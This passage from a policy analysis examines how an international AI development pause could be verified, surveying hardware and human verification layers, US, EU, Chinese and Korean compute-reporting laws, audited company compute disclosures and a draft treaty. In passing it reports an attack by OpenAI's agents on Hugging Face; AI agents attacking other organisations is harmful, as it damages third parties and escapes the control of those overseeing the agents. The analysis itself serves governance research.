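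Engineers could instead add a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, to existing chips. This is a secure processor attached to an AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. IFP judged in 2026 that no AI verification technology was mature.

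### Why use six layers?

Since every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues combine them into six layers. Each layer would be used both to check declared uses of compute and to search for undeclared ones.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of each chip's activity | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, compared with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
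| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Total activity, compared with re-runs of declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Hard for third parties to confirm |

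Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. A hidden flaw that made chips falsify their logs would not change the reading on an external power meter. An engineer who knew about the secret run could report it even if both the logs and the meter failed.

The layers are not fully independent. Network taps and analogue sensors would probably both rely on a trusted cluster to analyse their data, so a state that compromised the cluster could defeat both. The three layers that depend on people could fail together if a government kept the project to a small, loyal group. Those three are also the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain possible to circumvent until research advances substantially.

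### The Oxford proposal and its timetable

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes verification that doesn't rely on trusting the AI chips. Data centres would have separate, narrow-purpose verification hardware installed. The report also proposes building a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, where software could check sensitive records without showing them to either side. Keeping the verification hardware simple should help, because a rival can examine a small device with one job more thoroughly than a frontier AI chip.

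The scheme is designed for difficult conditions. It assumes that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover.

Their abstract says that verifying rules for AI development in data centres appears possible "within a few years" if states make a serious effort. Their summary table lists such rules as not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. IFP reports that, even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, which suggests that this effort had hardly begun by 2026. If it began in 2027, the five years would end in 2032, whereas leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, according to IFP.

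### What engineers are building

Some of the designs have reached the prototype stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot system for re-running work on a rack of H200s. The system combines network taps with DiFR, a method for checking repeated inference despite small differences between runs. Amodo gives no results for the pilot. The firm also provided the H200 for both single-chip power tests, and its other projects include wiping a chip's memory, which would help inspectors establish that no hidden model remained there.

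The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed on racks of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is valuable because most of the published methods for disguising workloads so far came from the same researchers who built the detectors.

Researchers also lack recordings from large clusters. Under a proposed open observatory, publicly funded computing centres would publish chip readings labelled as training, inference or non-AI work. Switzerland's Alps cluster, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, would be a natural starting point because Swiss researchers use it to develop an open model called Apertus. The data could show whether results from single chips also hold for large clusters. It would not verify compliance with a treaty, because the operators who volunteered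 would be ones nobody suspects, and anyone could still forge the readings.

IFP wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead AIVEC, a consortium with industry that would coordinate this work. The consortium would fund research teams and give them access to hardware. Lack of access is a major obstacle, since a single rack-scale system can cost over $3 million. The consortium would also run a contest in which teams operated small clusters under mock agreements and could win prizes by cheating without getting caught or by proving that another team had cheated.

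The largest project IFP recommends for its proposed consortium is a fully verifiable data centre that can run frontier workloads at a reasonable cost. IFP expects building it to take several pilot projects, with intelligence agencies among those trying to break the system.

### Can access replace missing technology?

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that most of the methods in their report need years of research. They remain hopeful because they think greater access, such as physical inspections, "can often substitute" for technology that isn't ready.

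Some checks clearly don't require new technology. Inspectors can count chips instead of relying on the chips to report their own locations, and can disconnect a rack instead of using software to prove it is idle. They can also trace cables to confirm that groups of chips have only slow connections. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce rules within one country without any new technology.

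Access helps much less when the chips are running normally. Reading a developer's code does not prove that the chips ran it, or that they ran nothing else. Scher and Thiergart suggest that temporary access to code could make it feasible to classify work by its power use, because inspectors could record how permitted jobs use power. Kimpson's results support this, but only if inspectors can be sure that nothing else runs during the recording. Interviews could start immediately, but nobody knows how often they would expose a well-organised violation. More intrusive access also strengthens the secrecy objections to inspection.

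Today, then, access could be more useful for verifying a shutdown, or a restricted service on isolated groups of chips, than for verifying normal operation. Suppose the site with 20,000 H100s kept 20 groups of 128 chips running for customers and switched off the rest. Even if the operator found a way around the slow links and combined all 2,560 running chips, it would need about three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 145 days if all 20,000 chips were running.

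## What compute reporting do laws already require?

Governments could set up a pause faster if they already collected the figures it needs, but they mostly don't. Existing reporting rules cover single models or a building's electricity use, and a compute threshold often only determines who has to report. The United States came closest to collecting a list of clusters, under a presidential order that lasted less than fifteen months.

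### The American reports that stopped

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report. Companies developing the largest models had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, built or held a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The cluster report resembled an inventory declaration, but it gave only a total for each cluster, not a list of chips. The initial thresholds were 10²⁶ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster.

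In January 2024 the department sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, American companies, including their foreign branches, would email the department if they planned any run or cluster above the thresholds in the next six months. The department would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company whose large projects had ended would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

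The cluster threshold was high, equal to 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or about 50,000 at 8-bit, and the proposal did not specify which precision to use. Either way, the 20,000-chip site in the earlier examples would have been exempt, although it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 145 days. Its user would still have had to report the run. The proposal improved on the order by counting any machines joined by fast enough data-centre networking, whereas the order counted only machines in a single data centre.

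The department's compulsory questions were all about models, covering their training, weights and safety tests. It could have added questions about chip types or tenants, but the proposal did not commit it to doing so. The department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. It estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15, which is a trivial amount of work for a company spending billions on data centres.

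The Defense Production Act, the Cold War law that authorised the survey, bars the government from disclosing the answers unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The government presumably still has the 2024 survey answers, but they are too old to serve as a baseline. A later president could order new reports under the same act if Congress keeps it in force.

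### State laws that use compute as a trigger

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of that state's law in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law's safety-framework and audit duties begin in 2028.

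SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a frontier model, giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish its safety framework and a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires nearly the same disclosures, but developers report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

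Neither list includes the training compute, the number of chips or the address of a data centre. A developer that files reveals that its model took more than 10²⁶ operations, but the form would be the same for a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations as for one of 10²⁸. The public report also comes too late for a pause, because it is due on release, when training is over. A company that kept a model for its own researchers would not have to publish a report, though a large company would have to cover the model in its quarterly risk summaries.

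Both laws count compute for the original training run and for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They don't mention failed runs, teacher models or synthetic data. The imaginary developer Corvane, whose project took between 6.8 and 13.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP depending on the counting rule, could therefore argue that its model is below the threshold in both states.

Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. Both states also exempt the internal-risk summaries and reports of serious safety incidents from public-records requests.

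New York might be able to require compute reporting without a new statute. Large developers must file a statement with the office every two years, giving their names, addresses, main owners and contacts "and all the information required by the office". The act also lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could try to add training compute or cluster locations by regulation, but a developer might argue in court that this went beyond what the legislature intended.

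### Bills in Congress

A federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), could close that route. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, and it also has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties depend on a developer's spending and revenue. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million, while a "very large" one has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion. Large developers would register each year with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The registration form covers the same identity and ownership details as New York's and also omits any compute figure.

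The bill would give outsiders access to records that could contain compute data. Large developers would need an annual audit, and very large ones would also have to hire a licensed assessor who reported at least every six months. Auditors and assessors could see any records reasonably necessary to judge the company's safety measures, but these provisions don't require them to account for its chips.

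The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable if the Secretary made a fresh finding. Each order would apply to a single model. The government would need a chip inventory, which the bill does not create, to find out whether the company had moved the work to other chips.

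The Under Secretary may raise the bill's compute threshold after considering factors that include improvements in algorithms and hardware, but may not lower it. A pause would need the power to lower it as algorithms improve. According to the summary, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and it targets the California, New York and Illinois laws.

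LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A separate Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also covers models rather than chips. It would make developers above a compute threshold submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

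### Export records and chip-location checks

Export controls give the US government some of its most detailed records of where AI chips went. A company applying for a licence names the buyer, the final user, the product and the quantity, and exporters must keep their records for five years. Licence information is generally confidential by law. Licence files don't cover chips that stay in the United States or go to countries where no licence is needed.

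The US Commerce Department has twice backed away from worldwide licensing for AI chip exports, which would have filled part of this gap. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended licence requirements worldwide, but four months later the department told its officials not to enforce them, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. In March 2026 it withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

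Congress is closer to requiring checks on chips that have already left. The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require a way of verifying whether exported AI chips have been illegally diverted. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) gives several options:

- **Visits.** Auditors periodically inspect the approved site or take an inventory.
- **Certificates.** An American company that keeps secure control of the chips certifies from time to time that all of them are accounted for.
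- **Pings.** A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply after 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 kilometres of the server. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

The version of the bill introduced in May 2025 would also have let the department keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. That would be close to the register a pause needs, though only for exported chips.

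In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out two weaknesses in the version that a House committee approved in March. Its inspections are "periodic" rather than random, so an owner with advance notice could move chips before inspectors arrived. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal background, but both points follow from the quoted text. A delay of up to a year could outlast many proposed pauses.

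The Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who sits on the House science committee, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation.

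The Chip Security Act may soon become law. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the bill includes the act and that Congress is on track to pass the new controls within days.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who were training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. These reports would have identified tenants that chip records miss, but only foreign ones. The rules were not yet final when Trump revoked the 2023 order, which had called for the training reports. The identity checks were also based on an order from January 2021.

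### The European Union's model files and energy database

The EU is the main jurisdiction that requires developers to give a government an actual figure for training compute. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts as posing "systemic risk" unless the provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so Corvane would have to report its model however it counted its training compute.

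The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. Developers will often know this before training ends because they reserve chips well in advance, as the Act's recitals note. This requirement is the closest current law comes to requiring notice of a planned training run.

Providers also keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can demand. It covers the compute used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. A form in the EU's voluntary code of practice also includes the training time in hardware-days for each type of chip, which can be used to check the declared compute. For example, 400,000 H100-days at 40% of peak speed would amount to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a provider that reported those hardware-days but declared a total of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would need to explain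 the difference.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine providers from August 2026. Officials must protect trade secrets, but the Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk. The main gap is that the duties apply only to models placed on the EU market. A company that trained a model in Texas and used it only in its own laboratories there would generally have nothing to report. The documentation also covers one model at a time, so it cannot show what the company's other chips were doing.

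Separately, the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation implementing it require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database every year. Operators report the site's location and owner, its installed power, floor area, electricity and water use, and a measure of server capacity.

The low reporting threshold would help verify a pause, because a 500-kilowatt site holds roughly 500 H100-equivalents, far fewer than satellites can reliably find. Inspectors could use the database as a list of places to visit, but they couldn't use it to identify which sites contain AI chips. Electricity use doesn't distinguish a bank's servers from a training cluster, and the capacity measure comes from a benchmark for ordinary servers. Sites that exclusively serve defence or civil protection are exempt. The Commission publishes only combined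 figures and keeps each site's data confidential.

### China and South Korea

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, have no compute threshold. Companies offering the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. During an inspection, officials can make them explain the source, scale and type of their training data, how they labelled it and how the algorithm works, but the measures don't list compute among these items. The measures also exclude models that a developer does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover most of a secret project.

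In China, a company that sells data-centre services needs a telecommunications licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Under the Energy Conservation Law, any organisation that uses energy equivalent to at least 10,000 tonnes of standard coal a year must file an annual energy report. At China's standard conversion rate, that much coal equals about 81 gigawatt-hours of electricity, or a constant load of 9.3 megawatts. A site as efficient as Huawei's at Horinger would reach that threshold with about 4,400 H100-equivalents. As in Europe, inspectors would have to estimate the number of chips from the reported energy use.

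South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of AI systems above a training-compute threshold to assess and manage the systems' risks and submit the results to the science ministry. A government decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The reports cover safety measures, much like California's.

### Who has a national inventory?

None of these laws creates a national register of AI chips. Governments may have compiled secret inventories, and their intelligence agencies probably know more than is public, but official figures are sparse. The 2024 US survey is confidential and covered only a few companies, and the EU database records electricity use rather than chips.

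China's industry ministry publishes a national total for "intelligent computing power", which it put at 788 EFLOPS (7.88 × 10²⁰ operations per second) in mid-2025. If the ministry used 16-bit speeds, as Chinese statistics on AI computing usually do, that equals about 790,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimates imply around 2 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025. Six months of growth would explain some of the difference, and the ministry may have missed smuggled chips or private clusters. Outsiders can't check this without a breakdown by site and chip type. In May 2025, the ministry also published a plan to give computing resources standard identifiers, so that customers could find and rent them anywhere in China. The plan is meant to build a market, but the identifiers would also make a register easier to compile.

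Laws provide even less for sharing between governments. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information, which could include a model's training compute, with foreign regulators that have signed suitable secrecy arrangements. New York's office may pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies. The United States could share survey answers collected under the Defense Production Act with an international inspectorate only after a presidential decision or a change in the law. None of these provisions requires two governments to exchange lists of chips.

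The table compares the data a pause would need with the nearest duty, including two American proposals that are not yet law.

| Data for a pause | Nearest legal duty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips by type and site | US export-licence records; location checks under the Chip Security Act, if it passes | Chips inside the United States and chips made elsewhere |
| Sites large enough for training | EU energy database; Chinese energy reports | No separate figure for AI chips; no current US equivalent |
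| Owner, host and tenant | EU database for owners and operators; proposed US identity checks for foreign cloud customers | Most tenants |
| Notice of a planned run | EU notification above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models not meant for the EU market; hardware reserved for the run |
| Size of a completed run | EU technical documentation | Same market limit; US state laws reveal only that a model passed 10²⁶ |
| Work done by every chip, and idle time | None | All of it |
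| Transfers and destruction of chips | US export records | Domestic transfers and retired chips |

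## What could companies report before any treaty exists?

No law requires a record of what every chip did, but a company could compile one from its own systems and publish a summary. On 10 November 2026, Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposed that frontier companies do this through verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD). Each company would regularly report how it divides its compute among AI research, safety research and external inference (serving customers). Outside auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support.

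### From job logs to an audited report

Dean and Larsen published a more detailed version a week later. A company would start from the job logs described earlier, convert the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and have AI and human reviewers sort the jobs by purpose. In their example company, 2% of compute serves customers but also produces training data. They count it as capabilities work, which raises that category from 64% to 66%. Another 4% goes to software that screens for misuse, and a further 4% goes to research that doesn't improve capabilities.

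An auditor would have to carry out two checks:

- **The visible compute follows the claimed split.** The auditor could pick jobs from the log, read their code and ask the people responsible what the work was for. Technical workload checks would help once they are ready.
- **No other compute exists.** A perfect log of 100,000 chips is no help if the company rents another 10,000 through a subsidiary. The auditor would need evidence from outside the log, such as cloud contracts, invoices and delivery records.

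Lifland considers the audited records essential and publication merely desirable. Publication would let competitors and the public trust a company that said it was slowing down. Dean and Larsen hope this would encourage others to follow. They would first put the report in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to financial disclosures or another channel with real legal liability. They expect liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures carefully, though executives could still lie and staff could deceive them.

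### Does every slowdown need these reports?

Lifland argues that nearly every slowdown short of switching off the chips needs VCAD, because a company could use chips that auditors don't watch to break almost any rule. This includes rules that require safeguards, such as monitoring AI agents. Those rules also need a fallback limit on research for when a company fails to comply.

One test of this argument is a delay before a company uses a new model in its own research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay as an experiment. As Häggström quotes it, the delay applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" and to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". An evaluator would need to know when training ended, which jobs used the model over the next 14 days and what each job was for. Lifland points out that researchers could get around such a delay by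 using the customer version or another company's model for the research. They could also run the new model on hidden chips.

Checking the delay therefore requires a full account of the company's compute and a record of which model each job used, but not a figure for safety research. Evaluators might need even less if they controlled access to the new model's weights during the wait and nobody had already made a copy.

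A rule requiring approval before large training runs needs less information about each job's purpose. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a company could list its large jobs individually and report one total for the rest. Auditors would still need the full inventory and would have to make sure no small jobs were parts of one large run.

Dean and Larsen think their basic reporting method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with 100,000 H100s could misreport the work of 6,000. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 48 days or 10²⁶ in about 16 months. An error of that size would be tolerable if the rule were a 20% cap on capabilities research, but it could hide an unapproved run if the rule were a low compute threshold.

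Both rules need a complete inventory, as Lifland says, but the case for dividing all compute by purpose is weaker. Lifland acknowledges this objection but argues that even if auditors could verify delayed training runs without VCAD, they would need it to verify a slowdown in software progress (improvements in algorithms and data). Whether companies should report the full split therefore depends on whether a pause has to slow research as well as training.

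### Software overhang

If a company delays only its large training runs, it could quickly build up a software overhang, meaning improvements it has not yet used in a large run. Suppose it stops large runs for a year, during which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third and its hardware doubles every six months. Its next run could then have the same effect as one with 12 times the compute of its last. Progress that would otherwise have been spread over several models, with time to test each one, could arrive in a single model.

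Anthropic's training delay shows how little a short pause may achieve. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes it as a delay of at least six weeks to pre-training the company's next model, from November to January. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, assuming that research continues. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, six weeks of research would make training about 13% more efficient by the time the delayed run starts. Anthropic could also use the chips reserved for that run to do experiments during the delay.

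Delaying the internal use of new models should have more effect, because it slows the research itself and applies again to every new model. Lifland projects that a 14-day wait, maintained throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm each other.

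A cap on research compute would be another way to prevent an overhang. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵

If a company cut the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20% and its research labour stayed the same, its software progress would fall to about 58% of its former rate. The drop could be larger because AI agents do some of the labour and run on the same compute.

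elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a post from the AI Futures Project, rate caps as about as good as delays in using new models, or slightly better. If politics allowed, they would use both. Of these rules, the cap has the clearest need for VCAD, since auditors can't enforce a percentage without knowing how the company calculated it.

### One company, two reports

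Suppose a company called Halden uses 100,000 H100s for two weeks, or 33.6 million chip-hours. A rule limits capabilities research to 35% of its compute. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. The table compares a report under their rule with one that Halden might prefer to file.

| Work | Share of compute | Dean and Larsen's rule | Halden's version |
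|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and experiments with new algorithms | 30% | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 8% | Capabilities | Safety |
| Testing a new model for dangerous abilities, with results that also guide the next training run | 5% | Capabilities | Safety |
| Research on detecting deception by models | 3% | Safety | Safety |
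| Coding agents that Halden's researchers use through its public service | 9% | Capabilities | Customers |
| A contractor that buys access to write training problems for Halden | 6% | Capabilities | Customers |
| Customer conversations that Halden later uses for training | 4% | Capabilities | Customers |
| Other customers | 28% | Customers | Customers |
| Idle | 7% | Idle | Idle |
| **Capabilities total** | | **62%** | **30%** |

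Halden is well over the limit in one report and well under it in the other, although both contain the same jobs and chip-hours. Every label in Halden's version has some basis. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests does make it safer, and the contractor is a paying customer.

Dean and Larsen's plan to publish descriptions of about 30 projects outside capabilities research would help with the safety category. If the auditor picked the projects at random, weighted by compute, about 24 of the 30 would come from Halden's two disputed safety jobs. Readers might notice what else those jobs achieved, unless Halden wrote the descriptions to hide it.

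A sample of only research projects would miss the disputed customer work, which is 19% of Halden's compute. The auditor could find some of this work in the logs by tracing access keys to Halden's employees and looking for conversations that were used in training. The contractor would be harder to identify, because the auditor might need its records too. Dean and Larsen warn that mislabelling research and using outside compute can distort a report even without deliberate deception, so they want companies to state that they do neither.

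Simpler definitions leave less room for argument. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let harmful work escape. They note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but they want to let companies do safety research and serve the public. If their definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider removing the exemption for narrow safety work. Removing it would raise the total in Halden's preferred report to 46%, which is over the limit, and would count the deception research as capabilities research, though nobody disputes that it is safety work.

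A larger safety share doesn't necessarily mean slower progress. Suppose Halden raised genuine safety research from 3% to 10% of its compute by taking the 7 percentage points from the share that serves customers. In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), this shift leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, although it can still reduce the risk of catastrophe. Anyone using the report to check a slowdown should therefore look mainly at the capabilities share.

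### Should publication be voluntary?

The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish breakdowns of their compute but would not require it. It also wants companies and industry bodies to voluntarily share information about the automation of AI research. Its proposed legislation covers how companies manage the risks of that automation, incident reports, whistleblower protection and specifications for how models should behave. More generally, it favours early measures that have few downsides if the risks prove small, don't penalise cautious companies and don't create a regulatory system that is easy to misuse.

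Voluntary publication takes little time or money, but it can put cautious companies at a disadvantage by revealing their priorities to rivals that may publish nothing. Under its own version of pacing, IFP would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to customers or safety if automated research crossed a risk threshold. The government would need a reliable breakdown of compute use to check whether they had, and companies that hadn't would have the least reason to volunteer one.

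### What companies publish now

Anthropic has come closest to publishing such a report. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, and research done by AI took about 12%.

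These figures are the company's own estimates for a single week, and they are shares of research compute, not of all compute. If research took 70% of Anthropic's compute, safety would account for about 4% of the total. If research took 40%, the safety share would be 2.4%. In Dean and Larsen's example, non-capabilities work similarly makes up about 6% of research compute.

Other voluntary figures describe models instead of chips. Kaplan published Anthropic's pre-training loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and noted that labs rarely share such data. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies could immediately publish each model's training compute, since they already know it. Outsiders could then compare completed runs with a threshold, but they would not learn how much compute went into experiments or hidden runs.

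Securities filings cover spending. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) write in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic's filing of 26 October to sell shares to the public gave outsiders their first largely audited view of its finances. They point out that the filing did not state how much Anthropic paid each of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By early November, Anthropic had also not filed its contracts to buy computing power from these companies. An auditor looking for undeclared chips would want both the payments and the contracts.

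Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that went to renting H100s, it would pay for about 2.3 million of them for the whole quarter at $2 an hour each, or about 1.5 million at $3. Spending therefore gives a rough check on total compute, but not on what the chips were used for. The check would be much more precise if the auditor could see the prices and chip types in the contracts.

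### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

Anthropic plans to have the embedded evaluators described earlier monitor the measurements it publishes, including its compute allocation. Amodei committed the company to these outside evaluators in September. They would also verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess models and training methods. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The first evaluators had started work by November, and Amodei wanted the law to require them at every frontier company.

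METR's study of Anthropic gives some idea of what such access allows. Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed data on training compute, staffing and model performance and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica. The team did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Embedded evaluators with broader access could compare a VCAD report with the job logs and question the engineers, which would help with cases like Halden's. They could also check contracts and invoices for undeclared chips, but they might miss chips kept out of the accounts.

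Evaluators may not be free to publish what they find. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, although METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings. Under a similar arrangement for compute, an auditor could publish the capabilities share and its margin of error while keeping the job records private.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, could bring auditors into more companies. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution"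 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarises part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

None of the four layers is a compute report. The auditors could test one if a company made it part of its internal controls.

The auditors' independence is another concern. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and could gain business from stricter rules. METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face gives the concern some support. According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, OpenAI paid for the credits that covered the investigation's $400,000 worth of AI processing. California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, under which the state would certify independent AI verifiers by 2028.

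## What would the proposed international agreements require?

A company's voluntary report does little to reassure a rival government, which has no right to see the records behind it. An international agreement could create that right. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025. It would require a register of chips and set rules for where chips may be, who approves training and how other countries may respond to a violation. MIRI concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist and describes many of the draft's numbers as guesses.

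### Gathering the chips

By the 120-day deadline for its first register, a government would also have to move every "covered chip cluster" into a declared site that inspectors monitor. A cluster is covered if it has more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed that limit. Chips in different places count together if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on the same job.

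Most large data centres would stay where they are. A site with over 10,000 H100-equivalents could become a monitored facility if its operator added seals and other security equipment, but clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into shared sites. Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. To persuade reluctant owners, governments could offer to buy their chips or provide cheap electricity. Governments could also pay for broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret. Military and intelligence sites would not be exempt, though inspectors might have less physical access there and rely more on automated checks.

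The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for small clusters. Under the draft treaty's planning table, governments would register clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100, but would not register clusters of 16 until the second year. The first register would probably omit some small clusters in every country, so a rival could not treat each omission as proof of cheating.

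### What 16 chips can do

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors would also check that the code used only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during and after training, and could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

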